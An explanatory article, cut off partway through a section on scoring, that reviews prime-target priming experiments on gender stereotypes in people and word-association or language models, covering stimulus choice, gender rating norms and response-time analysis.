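# Measuring gender stereotypes with prime-target pairs in people and language models

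## What a prime-target test is and what it is meant to measure

A prime-target test is an experiment in which one word or face appears shortly before another, and the experimenter measures how the first changes the response to the second. Cognitive psychologists developed the method to study how people retrieve words from memory. Social psychologists later used it to study gender stereotypes, for example by testing whether reading *nurse* makes *she* easier to process than *he*. Researchers have since built versions for language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

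A single trial lasts little more than a second. In the version that Banaji and Hardin published in 1996 as *Automatic Stereotyping*, the participant sits at a computer with one key marked M and another marked F. A cross appears for 500 milliseconds (ms), followed by a word such as *nurse* for 200 ms and a blank screen for 100 ms. Then a second word, such as *she*, appears and stays until the participant presses a key to classify it as male or female. The participant is told to ignore the first word and judge the second as quickly and accurately as possible. Each of 68 Yale students made 432 such judgments, with the words paired at random.

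The prime is the word that comes first, and the target is the word the participant judges. *Nurse* and *she* form a stereotype-consistent pair, while *nurse* and *he* form a stereotype-inconsistent one. The stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) is the time from the start of the prime to the start of the target, here 300 ms (200 ms of prime plus 100 ms of blank screen). The priming effect is the difference in response between inconsistent and consistent pairs. Definitional primes, such as *mother* or *king*, include gender in their meaning. Stereotypical primes, such as *nurse* or *mechanic*, can refer to any gender and are linked to one only by custom or the make-up of the workforce.

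### Semantic priming and spreading activation

The prime-target test is based on semantic priming, an older finding that people recognise a word faster when it comes with another word related to it in meaning. The usual starting point is an experiment with 12 high-school students in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (Meyer and Schvaneveldt, 1971). Each trial showed two strings of letters, one above the other, and the student pressed "yes" if both were real words. This was a form of the lexical decision task, in which participants decide whether a letter string is a word.

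Meyer and Schvaneveldt took half of their word pairs, such as *bread–butter* and *nurse–doctor*, from free association norms, which list the first words people give in response to a cue. They made the other half by shuffling the same words into pairs such as *bread–doctor* and *nurse–butter*. The students took 855 ms on average to accept an associated pair and 940 ms to accept an unassociated one, and the gap was more than 30 ms for 11 of the 12 students. They had no reason in this task to consider how the words were related. A second group of 12 judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both nonwords), and their gap was 117 ms.

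Strictly, this was not yet a prime-target test, since both strings were on the screen at once and there was no SOA to vary. Later experimenters, James Neely among the most influential of them, separated the two words in time. The effect is well established. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2026) reported it using data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages, with some variation in size between languages.

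The standard explanation is spreading activation. In the theory that Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus set out in 1975, memory is a network in which each concept is a node, and links that people learn over time join the nodes. Reading a word activates its node. Some of that activation passes along the links to neighbouring nodes, and a neighbour that is already partly active needs less further work when its own word appears. *Nurse* gives *doctor* a head start in this way, and if a person's memory also links *nurse* to women, it should give *she* one too. (Programmers can run the same idea as an algorithm on an actual network of words.)

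Meyer and Schvaneveldt offered two possible explanations, and their data did not decide between them. One was a "spread of excitation", which later textbooks present with more certainty than Meyer and Schvaneveldt did. The other was that memory works like a magnetic tape, where reading one location and then a distant one takes longer because the reading point has to travel. The tape more easily explained one of their results, that "different" responses were faster when the word stood above the nonword.

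Researchers no longer discuss the tape account, but spreading activation still has competitors. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* (Mangat, Taikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. On one account, a concept is a bundle of features, and *cat* helps *dog* because both have fur, a tail and four legs, without any link between nodes. Much of the argument concerns pairs such as *lion* and *stripes*, which have little in common except their connection to *tiger*. Several experimenters have found that seeing *lion* speeds up responses to *stripes*. This suggests that activation travels across two links, because a participant trying to predict the target from *lion* would be unlikely to guess *stripes*. But a later experiment found the effect only in versions of the task that left room for deliberate strategies, and its author concluded that participants look back from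 the target and search for the missing link. The choice between spreading activation and shared features matters less for a gender test, because on both accounts the prime makes the target easier to process through something in the participant's memory. That interpretation would be undermined if participants worked out the relation on purpose.

### Why the interval is short

Someone who reads *nurse* and has a second or two before the next word appears can form an expectation about it. A correct expectation speeds the response, and a wrong one slows it because the participant must first discard the words they had in mind. The resulting difference in response times would look exactly like priming but reflect a strategy. Neely showed in 1977 that explicit expectations do alter response times when the SOA is long. Forming them seems to take around 300 ms, so experimenters keep the SOA near or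 below that, hoping that only fast, unintended processes have time to act.

*Gender Picture Priming* (Lemm, Dabady and Banaji, 2005) describes an experiment in which Irene Blair and Mahzarin Banaji tested this directly with gender stereotypes. Participants classified first names as male or female after primes such as *gentle* or *ballet*, and some of them deliberately adopted a counter-stereotype strategy. The strategy easily removed the priming effect at an SOA of 2,000 ms, but not at 350 ms. This result is probably the best reason not to treat a short-SOA score as a considered judgment.

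Mangat and colleagues say the time needed to form an expectation is unclear and likely to vary from task to task, so 300 ms is not a clean boundary. A short SOA also does not stop participants from comparing the two words after the target appears, since they still have the prime in mind. There is some evidence that people do this. In one experiment with an SOA of only 240 ms, priming was larger when 75% of the pairs in the list were related than when 25% were, a difference that spreading activation alone would not produce. Mangat and colleagues argue that an experimenter can fully exclude strategy only with primes that last less than 50 ms and that participants cannot identify.

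Most gender experiments do not meet that standard. Banaji and Hardin showed each prime for 200 ms, long enough to read it, and 37 of their 68 participants noticed that the pairs related to gender. The results were the same whether or not participants had noticed, which is reassuring, though people can notice a relation without using it. The choice of SOA also varies. Serafini and Pesciarelli (2025) write in *The influence of gender stereotypical primes on the neural processing of words* that SOAs below 350 ms are usually used to avoid strategies, but they used 500 ms in their own experiment.

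### The basic contrast

A single response time is hard to interpret. A quick response to *she* after *nurse* might come from the pairing, or people might classify *she* quickly whatever precedes it. The experimenter therefore pairs every prime with every target. The times below are invented.

| Prime | Target *she* | Target *he* |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | 500 ms (consistent) | 530 ms (inconsistent) |
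| *mechanic* | 520 ms (inconsistent) | 495 ms (consistent) |

The priming effect is the mean time for inconsistent pairs minus the mean time for consistent pairs. Writing RT for response time:

$$\text{priming effect} = \frac{RT(\text{nurse, he}) + RT(\text{mechanic, she})}{2} - \frac{RT(\text{nurse, she}) + RT(\text{mechanic, he})}{2}$$

With these numbers, it is (530 + 520)/2 − (500 + 495)/2 = 525 − 497.5 = 27.5 ms. A positive result means participants were faster when the pair fitted the stereotype.

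To see what crossing achieves, suppose that each response time is the sum of a general level, an amount due to the prime, an amount due to the target, and an amount due to how the two fit together:

$$RT(p, t) = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_t + \gamma_{pt}$$

Each of the four words appears once among the inconsistent pairs and once among the consistent pairs, so its own contribution ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) cancels out of the formula and only the $\gamma$ terms remain. For example, if every response to *she* took 40 ms longer, the two times in that column would become 540 and 560 ms, but the priming effect would still be 545 − 517.5 = 27.5 ms. Someone who looked only at the *nurse* row would now find *he* 10 ms faster than *she* and conclude that the stereotype was reversed.

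An overall priming score can hide which primes produced the effect. Lemm and colleagues had 61 students classify drawings of men and women after reading words such as *secretary* or *congressman*, with an SOA of 200 ms. After feminine primes, the students took 512 ms for female faces and 542 ms for male faces, a gap of 30 ms. After masculine primes, they took 536 ms for female faces and 522 ms for male faces, a gap of 14 ms. Subtracting the mean for matching pairs from the mean for mismatched pairs gives 539 − 517 = 22 ms. After neutral primes, however, the students were already 11 ms faster on male faces, although this difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Adjusting for it leaves an effect of about 41 ms for the feminine primes and 3 ms for the masculine ones. The average is still 22 ms because the difference between the faces cancels out, but nearly all of the effect came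 from the feminine primes.

The cancellation is exact only if a slow word adds the same amount of time wherever it appears, and there is evidence that it does not. In a large experiment that Mangat and colleagues discuss, priming was greater for targets that people were slow to recognise anyway. The prime has longer to act when the target is recognised slowly. Crossing removes the slowness from the score but not the extra priming, so a comparison between two sets of targets can still be misleading.

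In a prime-target test, each response key keeps the same meaning throughout, while the word or face shown a fraction of a second before the target varies. The Implicit Association Test, which readers may know, instead assigns two categories to each key. For example, female names and family words might share one key while male names and career words share the other, with the pairing later reversed. The score compares response speed under the two arrangements.

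### Association, knowledge, belief and action

Suppose a participant shows a priming effect of 27.5 ms. A reader might draw at least four conclusions from this. The participant's memory may link *nurse* with women and *mechanic* with men. The participant may know that other people hold this stereotype. They may believe it themselves. Or they may be inclined to act on it, for instance by passing over a man who applies for a nursing job.

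A person can have any of these without the next. Someone who has spent years arguing that men make good nurses knows the stereotype well and rejects it. A link in memory does not require a mistaken or unfair generalisation either. Banaji and Hardin chose many of their stereotypical primes from occupations in which more than 90% of workers were of one gender, according to the 1990 US census. A participant who had only learned those proportions, from life or from reading, would probably show the effect.

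Researchers do not agree on what to call the thing they measure. Banaji and Hardin write of automatic gender beliefs. Serafini and Pesciarelli define a gender stereotype as generalised knowledge that a society shares about men and women, and Lemm and colleagues likewise interpret their results as evidence about knowledge of social categories. The term "belief" fits the evidence rather poorly. Banaji and Hardin also gave their participants a questionnaire on explicit gender stereotypes, and its correlation with the priming score was only .037. They interpret this as a sign that automatic and explicit stereotyping are separate, but a simpler interpretation is that the score does not measure belief. The result cannot settle the question, because with fewer than 70 participants it is compatible with a true correlation as high as about .27, and a noisy score would push any correlation towards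 zero. Still, it does not support inferring a person's opinions from their response times.

Lemm and colleagues asked participants to rate how masculine or feminine each prime was. Across 56 primes, the average rating correlated .74 with the strength and direction of priming, so words that people generally rate as feminine tend to speed up responses to female faces. Some primes, such as *congresswoman*, are feminine by definition, which must have raised the correlation. This result is compatible with the figure of .037, which comes from comparing people rather than words and shows that the score did not pick out those who endorsed the stereotypes. Together, the results seem to measure associations that most speakers of a language share, and are a poor guide to what any one speaker thinks.

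These experiments are even weaker evidence of how people act, because none of them observed a participant hiring, grading or promoting anyone. Blair and Banaji's participants could remove the effect when they had two seconds and a reason to, and most decisions that matter to other people allow more time.

So the test gives direct evidence only about association in memory, and even that evidence is uncertain. In a task with keys for male and female, the word *nurse* might itself suggest an answer (response priming) and produce the same difference in response time.

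Researchers have used "activation" for four different quantities. In response-time experiments, they treat a faster key press as a sign that the prime had already activated the target. In brain-potential experiments, the sign is a smaller N400. The N400 is a negative swing in scalp voltage that appears roughly 300 to 500 ms after a target and is larger when the target does not fit what came before. In a simulated network, activation is a number that a program computes for the target's node after activating the prime's node. With a language model, it is the probability that the model assigns to a word such as *she* once the prime is in the text, usually relative to its probability for *he*.

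Only the simulated network's measure is activation by definition. Experimenters infer activation from response times and brain potentials, and a system that outputs a probability need not have a node for *she* at all. More activation should mean a shorter response time and a smaller N400, but a higher activation level and a higher probability. For activation levels and probabilities, the score must therefore be consistent minus inconsistent, so that a positive score means the same thing as it does for response times and the N400.

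## Choosing the words and forming the pairs

To build a prime-target test, a researcher has to choose the primes and targets, find a source for their gender labels, and decide whether to add neutral primes. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) built such a test for networks of word associations. Their primes are five pairs: *woman/man*, *female/male*, *mother/father*, *girl/boy* and *feminine/masculine*. They paired every prime with all 50 targets, of which 25 fit stereotypes of women, such as *gentle* and *emotional*, and 25 fit stereotypes of men, such as *forceful* and *logical*.

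| | 25 female-typed targets | 25 male-typed targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 female primes | 125 consistent pairs | 125 inconsistent pairs |
| 5 male primes | 125 inconsistent pairs | 125 consistent pairs |

Ten primes and 50 targets make 500 pairs, 250 consistent and 250 inconsistent. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) set out the comparison formally in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*. They hold the target fixed and swap the prime for its partner, comparing *woman–gentle* with *man–gentle* and *mother–gentle* with *father–gentle*. Five prime pairs and 25 female-typed targets give 125 matched differences, and the 25 male-typed targets give another 125. Partners must have the same linguistic function, so *woman* goes with *man* and not with *sir*, which is a form of address.

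Holding the target fixed removes the effect of how easy or difficult *gentle* is in general, but not the general effect of the prime. Suppose people respond 10 ms faster after *mother* than after *father*, whatever the target. For that pair of primes, the priming effect will be 10 ms too large for female-typed words and 10 ms too small for male-typed words. The average of the two effects is still correct, but Abramski and colleagues report the two sets separately, so a difference between them could come from the primes. They rescale their activation levels partly to deal with this kind of problem. Researchers using response times can average the two sets or add a baseline.

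### Which word carries the stereotype

The stereotypical word can be either the prime or the target. In *nurse–she*, the prime is stereotypically female and the target is female by definition, while *woman–gentle* reverses the order. If both words include gender in their meaning, as in *king–he*, a priming effect shows only that participants know what the words mean. If neither does, as in *nurse–gentle*, the effect is hard to interpret, because people may expect nurses of any gender to be gentle.

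Pairs like *king–he* are still worth including, since a procedure that fails to detect them is unlikely to detect a stereotype. In *Beyond Gender Stereotypes in Language Comprehension*, Canal, Garnham and Oakhill (2015) used 80 role nouns with definitional gender and 80 with stereotypical gender in the same experiment. This let them compare readers' reactions to a contradiction, such as a king who sees "herself" in the mirror, with their reactions to a less likely pairing, such as an architect who sees "herself".

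The kind of target also limits which tasks researchers can use. Participants can press a key to sort pronouns, first names and faces as male or female. This works less well for adjectives such as *gentle*, because sorting them by gender amounts to asking for the stereotype. Lexical decision, in which participants judge whether a string of letters is a word, works with any word but not with faces.

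Pronouns are short, common and clearly gendered, but there are so few that each participant sees the same ones repeatedly. First names are plentiful but differ in familiarity, and Lemm and colleagues cite an experiment in which more familiar names were stronger primes. Faces are useful because they never appear in text. *Nurse* and *she* often occur close together in writing, so a link between them might reflect word use more than ideas about people. That explanation is less plausible if *nurse* also speeds up responses to a woman's face. However, priming between words and pictures is usually weaker than priming within one medium, so failing to find it is weaker evidence against a link, and faces can't be used in a network of words.

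With occupations, a researcher can look up how many women do the job. Traits have no such external check.

### Where the gender labels come from

To find the share of women in an occupation, the researcher can use official statistics or ask people to estimate it. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared the two methods for British English and found that people are generally good at estimating the share. The ratings came from an earlier study in which 281 people judged 422 role nouns on an 11-point scale from 0% to 100% women. Garnham and colleagues found official or other reliable figures for 290 of these nouns, and the ratings correlated with those figures at .755. The correlation rose to .849 for the 205 nouns whose figures they considered unproblematic.

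The remaining nouns show why a census figure can mislead. Official statistics group jobs in ways that ordinary speakers do not. Zoologists are in a category with all other biological scientists, and the word *manager* appears in 1,336 job descriptions under 121 different codes. Small groups are also a problem. The statistics imply that no shoemakers are women, but only because the number was too small to estimate reliably. Garnham and colleagues calculated that the count of 6,305 men could leave out up to 4,713 women, so the true share of women could be anything from 0% to 43%. For seven nouns, including *tailor*, *barber* and *butler*, people's estimates of the share of men were more than 50 percentage points above the official figure. Of those seven official figures, only the one for *barber* was sound, so these cases are weak evidence that people exaggerate male stereotypes.

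Ratings are also flawed because people avoid the ends of the scale. The average ratings ran only from 15% to 84% women, while the official shares covered the whole range. Some raters may have known of exceptions or wanted to look open-minded.

For choosing primes, ratings are usually the better source. As a later commentary by the same team, *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, points out, people interpret a text using their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Census shares are useful for a different purpose, which is to find out whether a stereotype is accurate. (The commentary adds that an accurate belief is not necessarily a benign one.)

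The instructions to raters matter. Canal and colleagues used ratings from people who had been told to judge how the world is, not how it ought to be. They took the 80 most strongly gendered nouns. On an 11-point scale from female to male, the female nouns averaged 3.21 and the male nouns 9.24, about equally far from the midpoint of 6.

Raters should also resemble the participants. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns* (Gabriel, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides ratings of the same 422 nouns by Chinese, Finnish and Russian speakers, so researchers working in those languages don't have to rely on British ratings. Even these ratings, which date from 2015 to 2019, may be out of date, because the gender make-up of an occupation can change.

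Census data don't cover traits, so researchers often borrow trait words from earlier lists. Abramski and colleagues took theirs from *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). Gaucher and colleagues had compiled 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries from lists published between 1974 and 2004. Many entries are stems, such as *aggress-* and *nurtur-*, because they were meant for counting words in advertisements by computer.

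Word counts from job advertisements support only the masculine half of the list. In 493 online advertisements, masculine entries made up 0.97% of the words for male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for female-dominated jobs. Feminine entries made up 0.57% and 0.67%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The pattern was the same in 3,640 advertisements for student placements. Gaucher and colleagues also asked 43 students to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. The average estimate was 43% when the advertisement used masculine words and 49% when it used feminine ones. So the two lists differ in their associations with gender, at least when an advertisement contains many of the words. These results don't show whether any single word is associated with gender, and *loyal* or *analytical* may well have little connection with it for most people today.

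The remedy is to collect fresh ratings of every word from people like the participants, and drop the words rated near the midpoint. Ratings can also show that one group of words is more strongly gendered than the other. When Lemm and colleagues asked their own participants to rate the primes from 1 (masculine) to 7 (feminine), the feminine primes averaged 6.26 and the masculine ones 2.70. The feminine primes were 2.26 points from the midpoint and the masculine ones only 1.30, which may be why the feminine primes had a much larger effect. If they had used the ratings to select the primes, they could have balanced the two groups in advance.

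### Can a language model supply the ratings?

Asking a language model for ratings is quicker and cheaper than recruiting raters. In *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) compared the two methods on 116 German noun phrases for people, such as the equivalents of *movie star* and *genius*. They asked 132 people and three models whether each phrase suggested a man, a woman or neither, and how strongly. Each phrase received 33 answers from people and 33 from each model.

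The most common human answer was "neither" for 65 phrases, "male" for 39 and "female" for 11, with one tie. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 69 phrases "neither", 31 "male" and 16 "female", and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta gave 67, 36 and 13. The smaller Llama model labelled 111 of the 116 phrases "male" and never answered "neither", so researchers cannot assume that every model is suitable for this task.

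The larger models did not reproduce the disagreement among people. All 33 people agreed on only two phrases, while each of these models gave the same answer all 33 times for most phrases. This is partly because Lang and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, and because asking one model 33 times is not much like asking 33 people. The researchers conclude that model ratings may help select items but add little to calculations that depend on variation, such as how many participants an experiment needs.

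That seems right for an experiment on people, provided that human raters check the final list. But if the experiment is on a language model, the test would be partly circular, because words that a model has labelled as female-typed are likely to show a female association in the same model, or in one trained on similar text.

### Problems in the adjective list

The most serious problem with the 50 targets is that the female-typed and male-typed words differ in valence, or how pleasant a word is. Of the 25 female-typed words, only *nagging* and *submissive* are clearly unpleasant, and one of the others is *pleasant*. The male-typed words include *aggressive*, *greedy*, *hostile*, *reckless* and *stubborn*. Suppose that people associate women with pleasant things slightly more than they do men, but have no gender stereotypes about particular traits. *Woman* would then activate *kind* and *honest*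 more than *man* would, and *man* would activate *greedy* and *hostile* more. All four results would count as gender stereotyping.

Some words can distinguish an effect of stereotypes from an effect of pleasantness. If stereotypes cause the effect, *nagging* should be more active after *woman*, and *confident* and *courageous* after *man*. If pleasantness causes it, *nagging* should be more active after *man*, and the other two after *woman*. Two unpleasant female-typed words are too few for a proper test, but Gaucher and colleagues' list includes others, such as *whining*. It would be better to match the two sets for pleasantness from the beginning, for example by pairing *kind* with *courageous* and *nagging* with *stubborn*. Pleasantness ratings exist for some 20,000 English words, and Abramski and colleagues used them in their 2025 paper to study attitudes to religions. Sandra Bem's 1974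 trait inventory, which Canal and colleagues gave to their participants, is also a precedent, since its 20 masculine and 20 feminine traits are all desirable.

A second difficulty is that some pairs may be linked by meaning. To mother someone is to look after them, so *mother–nurturing*, which was strong in all of Abramski and colleagues' networks, may come more from the verb's definition than from a stereotype. A simple check is to test whether *woman* and *girl* also activate *nurturing* more than *man* and *boy* do, which would show whether the association is with women in general or only with motherhood. The neutral prime *parent* would also show how much of the effect comes from having children.

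The pair *feminine/masculine* is even more troublesome. *Feminine* means having qualities that people consider typical of women, such as gentleness, so even someone who thinks the stereotype is nonsense would connect the word with gentleness. *Feminine* and *masculine* also appear in the list that supplied the targets. In the 2025 paper, *masculine* had strong links to many of the male-typed targets in every network, while *father* had weak ones.

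One can easily test how much such pairs matter by leaving them out. Removing *feminine/masculine* leaves 400 prime-target pairs and 100 matched differences for each set of targets. Removing *mother/father* as well leaves 300 pairs and 75 differences.

Each of the five prime pairs supplies 25 of the original 125 differences, so the differences are not independent evidence, and one unusual pair can shift the whole score. The most informative version of the check is to leave out each pair in turn and report all five scores.

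Many of the words have several senses. *Kind* can mean a sort, *tender* can describe meat and *warm* can describe weather. Among the primes, *man* can mean humanity, *father* can mean a priest, and *male* and *female* can describe plugs. Abramski and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in their networks, which have a single node for each word and so mix its senses. People probably read *warm* as a personality trait after seeing twenty other traits, but these networks cannot use that context. The researcher can replace ambiguous words with clearer ones (*caring* for *kind*) or recompute the score without them. *Leader* is the only plain noun among the male-typed words, so it would not fit a sentence such as "The woman is very ...", where the other targets would.

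Length is less of a concern because the female-typed words average 8.3 letters and the male-typed words 8.7. However, four of the female-typed words (*kind*, *warm*, *loyal* and *quiet*) have five letters or fewer, while none of the male-typed words do, and short words also tend to be common. If people recognise the male-typed words more slowly, those words may show more priming for that reason alone. Researchers usually address this by matching the sets on frequency and length, as Banaji and Hardin did when they chose non-pronouns to go with their pronouns.

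### A longer list in four topics

*The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2026) kept the ten primes and extended the targets to 172 words, half female-typed and half male-typed.

| Topic | Female-typed | Male-typed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 25 | 25 | *gentle*, *dominant* |
| Home and career | 25 | 25 | *laundry*, *salary* |
| Art and science | 18 | 18 | *poetry*, *calculus* |
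| Professions | 18 | 18 | *librarian*, *plumber* |

This makes 1,720 pairs, and Abramski and colleagues score each topic separately. This helps mainly because the topics have different weaknesses. Pleasantness is unlikely to explain a link between men and *calculus*, so an effect that appears in all four topics is more convincing than one that appears only in traits. A researcher who wants a single score can leave out one topic at a time, as with the primes.

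The new words bring new problems. The home list includes *birth*, *infant*, *child* and *parent*, which are related in meaning to *mother*, *father*, *girl* and *boy*. *Technician* and *journalist* are listed as female professions, which rating norms might not support. The traits now mix adjectives with nouns and verbs, such as *aggression*, *assert* and *nag*. *Physics* appears as *physic*, an old word for medicine, presumably because preparing the association data turned plurals into singulars.

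### What neutral primes add

None of these designs for networks includes neutral primes. Without them, a priming effect of 22 ms could mean that consistent primes speed people up, that inconsistent primes slow them down, or some of each. A neutral prime splits the effect in two:

$$RT_{\text{inconsistent}} - RT_{\text{consistent}} = \underbrace{(RT_{\text{neutral}} - RT_{\text{consistent}})}_{\text{help}} + \underbrace{(RT_{\text{inconsistent}} - RT_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{hindrance}}$$

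In Lemm and colleagues' experiment with drawings of men and women, participants took 535 ms to respond to female faces and 524 ms to respond to male faces after neutral primes. Feminine primes sped up responses to female faces by 23 ms (535 − 512) and slowed responses to male faces by 18 ms (542 − 524). Masculine primes sped up responses to male faces by 2 ms (524 − 522) and slowed responses to female faces by 1 ms (536 − 535).

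Truly neutral primes are hard to find. Lemm and colleagues' neutral words averaged 3.74 on their seven-point scale, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. Banaji and Hardin found that people were still faster to classify male pronouns than female ones after words ending in *-person*, such as *chairperson*. They also used a row of Zs, which has neither gender nor meaning. People may process it faster than a real word, in which case it is a baseline for seeing no word at all.

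In the 500-pair design, *person*, *parent* and *child* could serve as neutral partners for *woman/man*, *mother/father* and *girl/boy*, which would add 150 pairs. *Feminine/masculine* has no everyday neutral equivalent. Each neutral word needs to be rated for gender association first, since *parent*, for example, may well suggest a mother more than a father. A poor choice would distort the separate estimates of help and hindrance but not their total, because the time for the neutral pair cancels when the two are added.

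## Measuring response times in people

The procedure that Banaji and Hardin used for gender developed from earlier research on race. In 1986, Dovidio, Evans and Tyler showed participants the word *black* or *white*, followed by a trait such as *intelligent* or *lazy*, and asked whether the trait could ever be true of that group. White participants answered faster when the trait fitted the stereotype. But participants had to relate the two words to answer the question, and the SOA was long enough for them to prepare an answer, so the result could reflect deliberate thought.

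Banaji and Hardin shortened the SOA to 300 ms, told participants to ignore the prime, and asked only about the target. They also replaced the two group labels with 150 words so that the result would depend less on any one prime. They used pronouns as targets because *she* and *he* clearly mark gender.

### Is the pronoun male or female?

The first experiment used six pronouns (*he*, *him*, *his*, *she*, *her* and *hers*) and 200 primes, divided equally among female words, male words, neutral words and a row of Zs. About half of the gendered words were definitional and half were stereotypical.

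After some practice, the 68 students completed three blocks of trials, classifying each pronoun with the M or F key. Half of them had the two keys swapped, so that a faster hand could not favour one gender. Of each student's 432 judgments, 108 were of consistent pairs and 108 were of inconsistent pairs. In the rest, the pronoun followed a neutral word or Zs. The students then completed three questionnaires about gender, and the experimenters asked them what they had noticed.

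Banaji and Hardin discarded the wrong answers (3.8%) and the 208 responses slower than 1,300 ms, which was three standard deviations above the mean. They took logarithms of the remaining times and tested whether the effect of the prime's gender depended on the pronoun's gender. This interaction is the priming effect, and it was very clear, with F(1, 66) = 117.56. F compares the variation due to an effect with the variation expected from chance, and is close to 1 when there is no effect. Participants responded faster to male pronouns after male primes than after female ones, and female pronouns showed the opposite pattern. Male and female participants did not differ reliably.

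Both kinds of prime worked, but not equally well. Banaji and Hardin give effect sizes of *d* = .78 for definitional primes and .47 for stereotypical ones, which they call large and moderate. Cohen's *d* is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and they do not specify which standard deviation they used. This matters to anyone comparing their results with another experiment's. Dividing the mean priming effect by its standard deviation across participants gives about 1.24 and .52. (This can be calculated from the F values, as the square root of F over the square root of the number of participants.)

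Some of the primes differed only in their endings, such as *chairman*, *chairperson* and *chairwoman*. The times below are converted from the reported logarithms.

| Prime ending | Male pronoun | Female pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| *-man* | 493 ms | 520 ms |
| *-person* | 506 ms | 527 ms |
| *-woman* | 527 ms | 494 ms |

The priming effect for *-man* and *-woman* together is about 30 ms. The middle row matters for a separate claim, that supposedly generic words such as *mankind* and *layman* make people think of men. After such words, participants responded about 26 ms faster to male pronouns than to female ones. Banaji and Hardin count this as evidence for the claim, but the gap was already 21 ms after words ending in *-person*, so the generic words may have added very little. In the second experiment, *layman* and *mankind* made no difference.

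### Is the word a pronoun?

Keys marked M and F draw attention to gender, and a prime such as *nurse* can suggest which key to press. In their second experiment, Banaji and Hardin therefore asked 60 participants only whether each target was a pronoun, so that *she* and *he* required the same key. The other targets were *it*, *me* and four short words that are not pronouns, such as *do* and *all*. Each participant made 720 judgments, and only seven of the 60 guessed that the pairs had to do with gender.

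Priming was much weaker in this experiment and only just passed the usual threshold for statistical reliability, F(1, 56) = 4.63. The mean effect was about .28 times its standard deviation across participants, compared with 1.31 times in the first experiment. The participants' gender had a larger effect than the prime. Men tended to be faster at recognising *he* and women at recognising *she*, F(1, 56) = 17.95.

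Definitional primes still produced a priming effect in both men and women (F = 8.70). For stereotypical primes, Banaji and Hardin report no simple priming effect but a pattern that depended on the participant's gender, although this dependence fell short of statistical significance (F = 3.49, p < .07). Men responded faster to *he* than to *she* regardless of the prime. Women responded faster to *she* than to *he* after female primes, and they responded faster to *he* after male primes than after female primes.

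The women's two results look like priming, but each has another possible explanation. Women were faster for *she* in general, which could explain the first result. Participants as a whole responded faster after male stereotypical primes than after female ones, which could explain the second. The crossed comparison would remove both tendencies, and the study reports no reliable effect for it.

Banaji and Hardin write in their general conclusion that priming occurred whether or not the judgment concerned gender, and with both definitional and stereotypical primes. Each statement is true, but together they could easily lead a reader to conclude that *nurse* primed *she* even when the task had nothing to do with gender. The second experiment does not show that, because its clear effect came from words like *mother*, which refer to women by definition. Banaji and Hardin are more careful in the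 results section, where they say that stereotypical primes suggest limits to how general the effect is.

The second experiment doesn't rule out an effect of stereotypical primes in such a task either. If their true effect were half as large as that of the definitional primes, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

### First names, faces and pictures

Other researchers kept the basic design and changed the primes and targets. Blair and Banaji (1996) used first names such as *Adam* and *Alice* as targets. In *What's in a Forename?*, Mitchell, Pendry and Macrae (2002) instead used first names as primes and asked participants to judge stereotypically masculine or feminine words. Priming occurred in this direction too, and familiar names were stronger primes than unfamiliar ones.

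With faces, familiarity seems to have the opposite effect. In *Spontaneous Gender Categorization in Masking and Priming Studies*, Habibi and Khurana (2012) showed 34 participants a face for 150 ms before a string of letters, and asked whether the letters formed a word. The real words were gender-stereotyped, such as *pink* and *strong*. Strangers' faces sped up responses to words that fitted their gender, while celebrities' faces did not, and the difference was statistically reliable. Habibi and Khurana suggest that people who recognise a face have more useful information than its gender. This need not contradict the result for names, because a familiar first name, unlike a celebrity's face, belongs to thousands of people.

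Their result is also relevant to the weak point in Banaji and Hardin's second experiment, because they found priming even though the targets were linked to gender only by stereotype and the task had no keys for male and female. However, their result comes from one fairly small experiment, with 12 pairs of each kind per participant.

Lemm and colleagues used both words and pictures as primes. In their experiment with word primes and drawings of people, stereotypical primes worked about as well as words with gendered endings such as *congresswoman*. This differs from what Banaji and Hardin found, but the comparison was imperfect because the stereotypical primes included *goddess*, which is feminine by definition, and *god*, which is arguably masculine by definition.

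Their second experiment used only pictures. They asked 40 students to classify 900 pictures as masculine, feminine or neutral, and kept the 200 that students classified most quickly and consistently. About half showed men or women, and the others showed objects and animals associated with one gender, such as an oven mitt or a baseball mitt. Another 64 students then saw pictures in pairs and classified the second picture of each pair as masculine or feminine, with an SOA of 200 ms.

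| Prime picture | Target picture | Consistent | Inconsistent | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 613 ms | 640 ms | 27 ms |
| Person | Object or animal | 661 ms | 681 ms | 20 ms |
| Object or animal | Person | 616 ms | 631 ms | 15 ms |
| Object or animal | Object or animal | 657 ms | 673 ms | 16 ms |

All four effects were statistically reliable. An oven mitt has no gender, so the lower two rows are good evidence that stereotypical associations extend beyond words that occur together in text. Participants could have silently named the pictures, but Lemm and colleagues think this unlikely in 200 ms, especially for complicated scenes such as two men rowing a boat. A more serious limitation is that participants again pressed keys for masculine and feminine, so a picture of a drill could have suggested an answer just as a word could.

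### Turning response times into a score

Response times have a long tail of slow responses, because a lapse in concentration can add two seconds, while reading a word and pressing a key always takes more than 50 ms. Priming effects are often around 20 ms, so the treatment of a few slow responses can matter a great deal. If one participant's times were 480, 500, 520, 540 and 1,900 ms, the mean would be 788 ms with the slowest response and 510 ms without it.

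| Treatment | Resulting average |
|---|---|
| Keep all five | 788 ms |
| Exclude the slowest | 510 ms |
| Replace the slowest with a limit of 1,300 ms | 668 ms |
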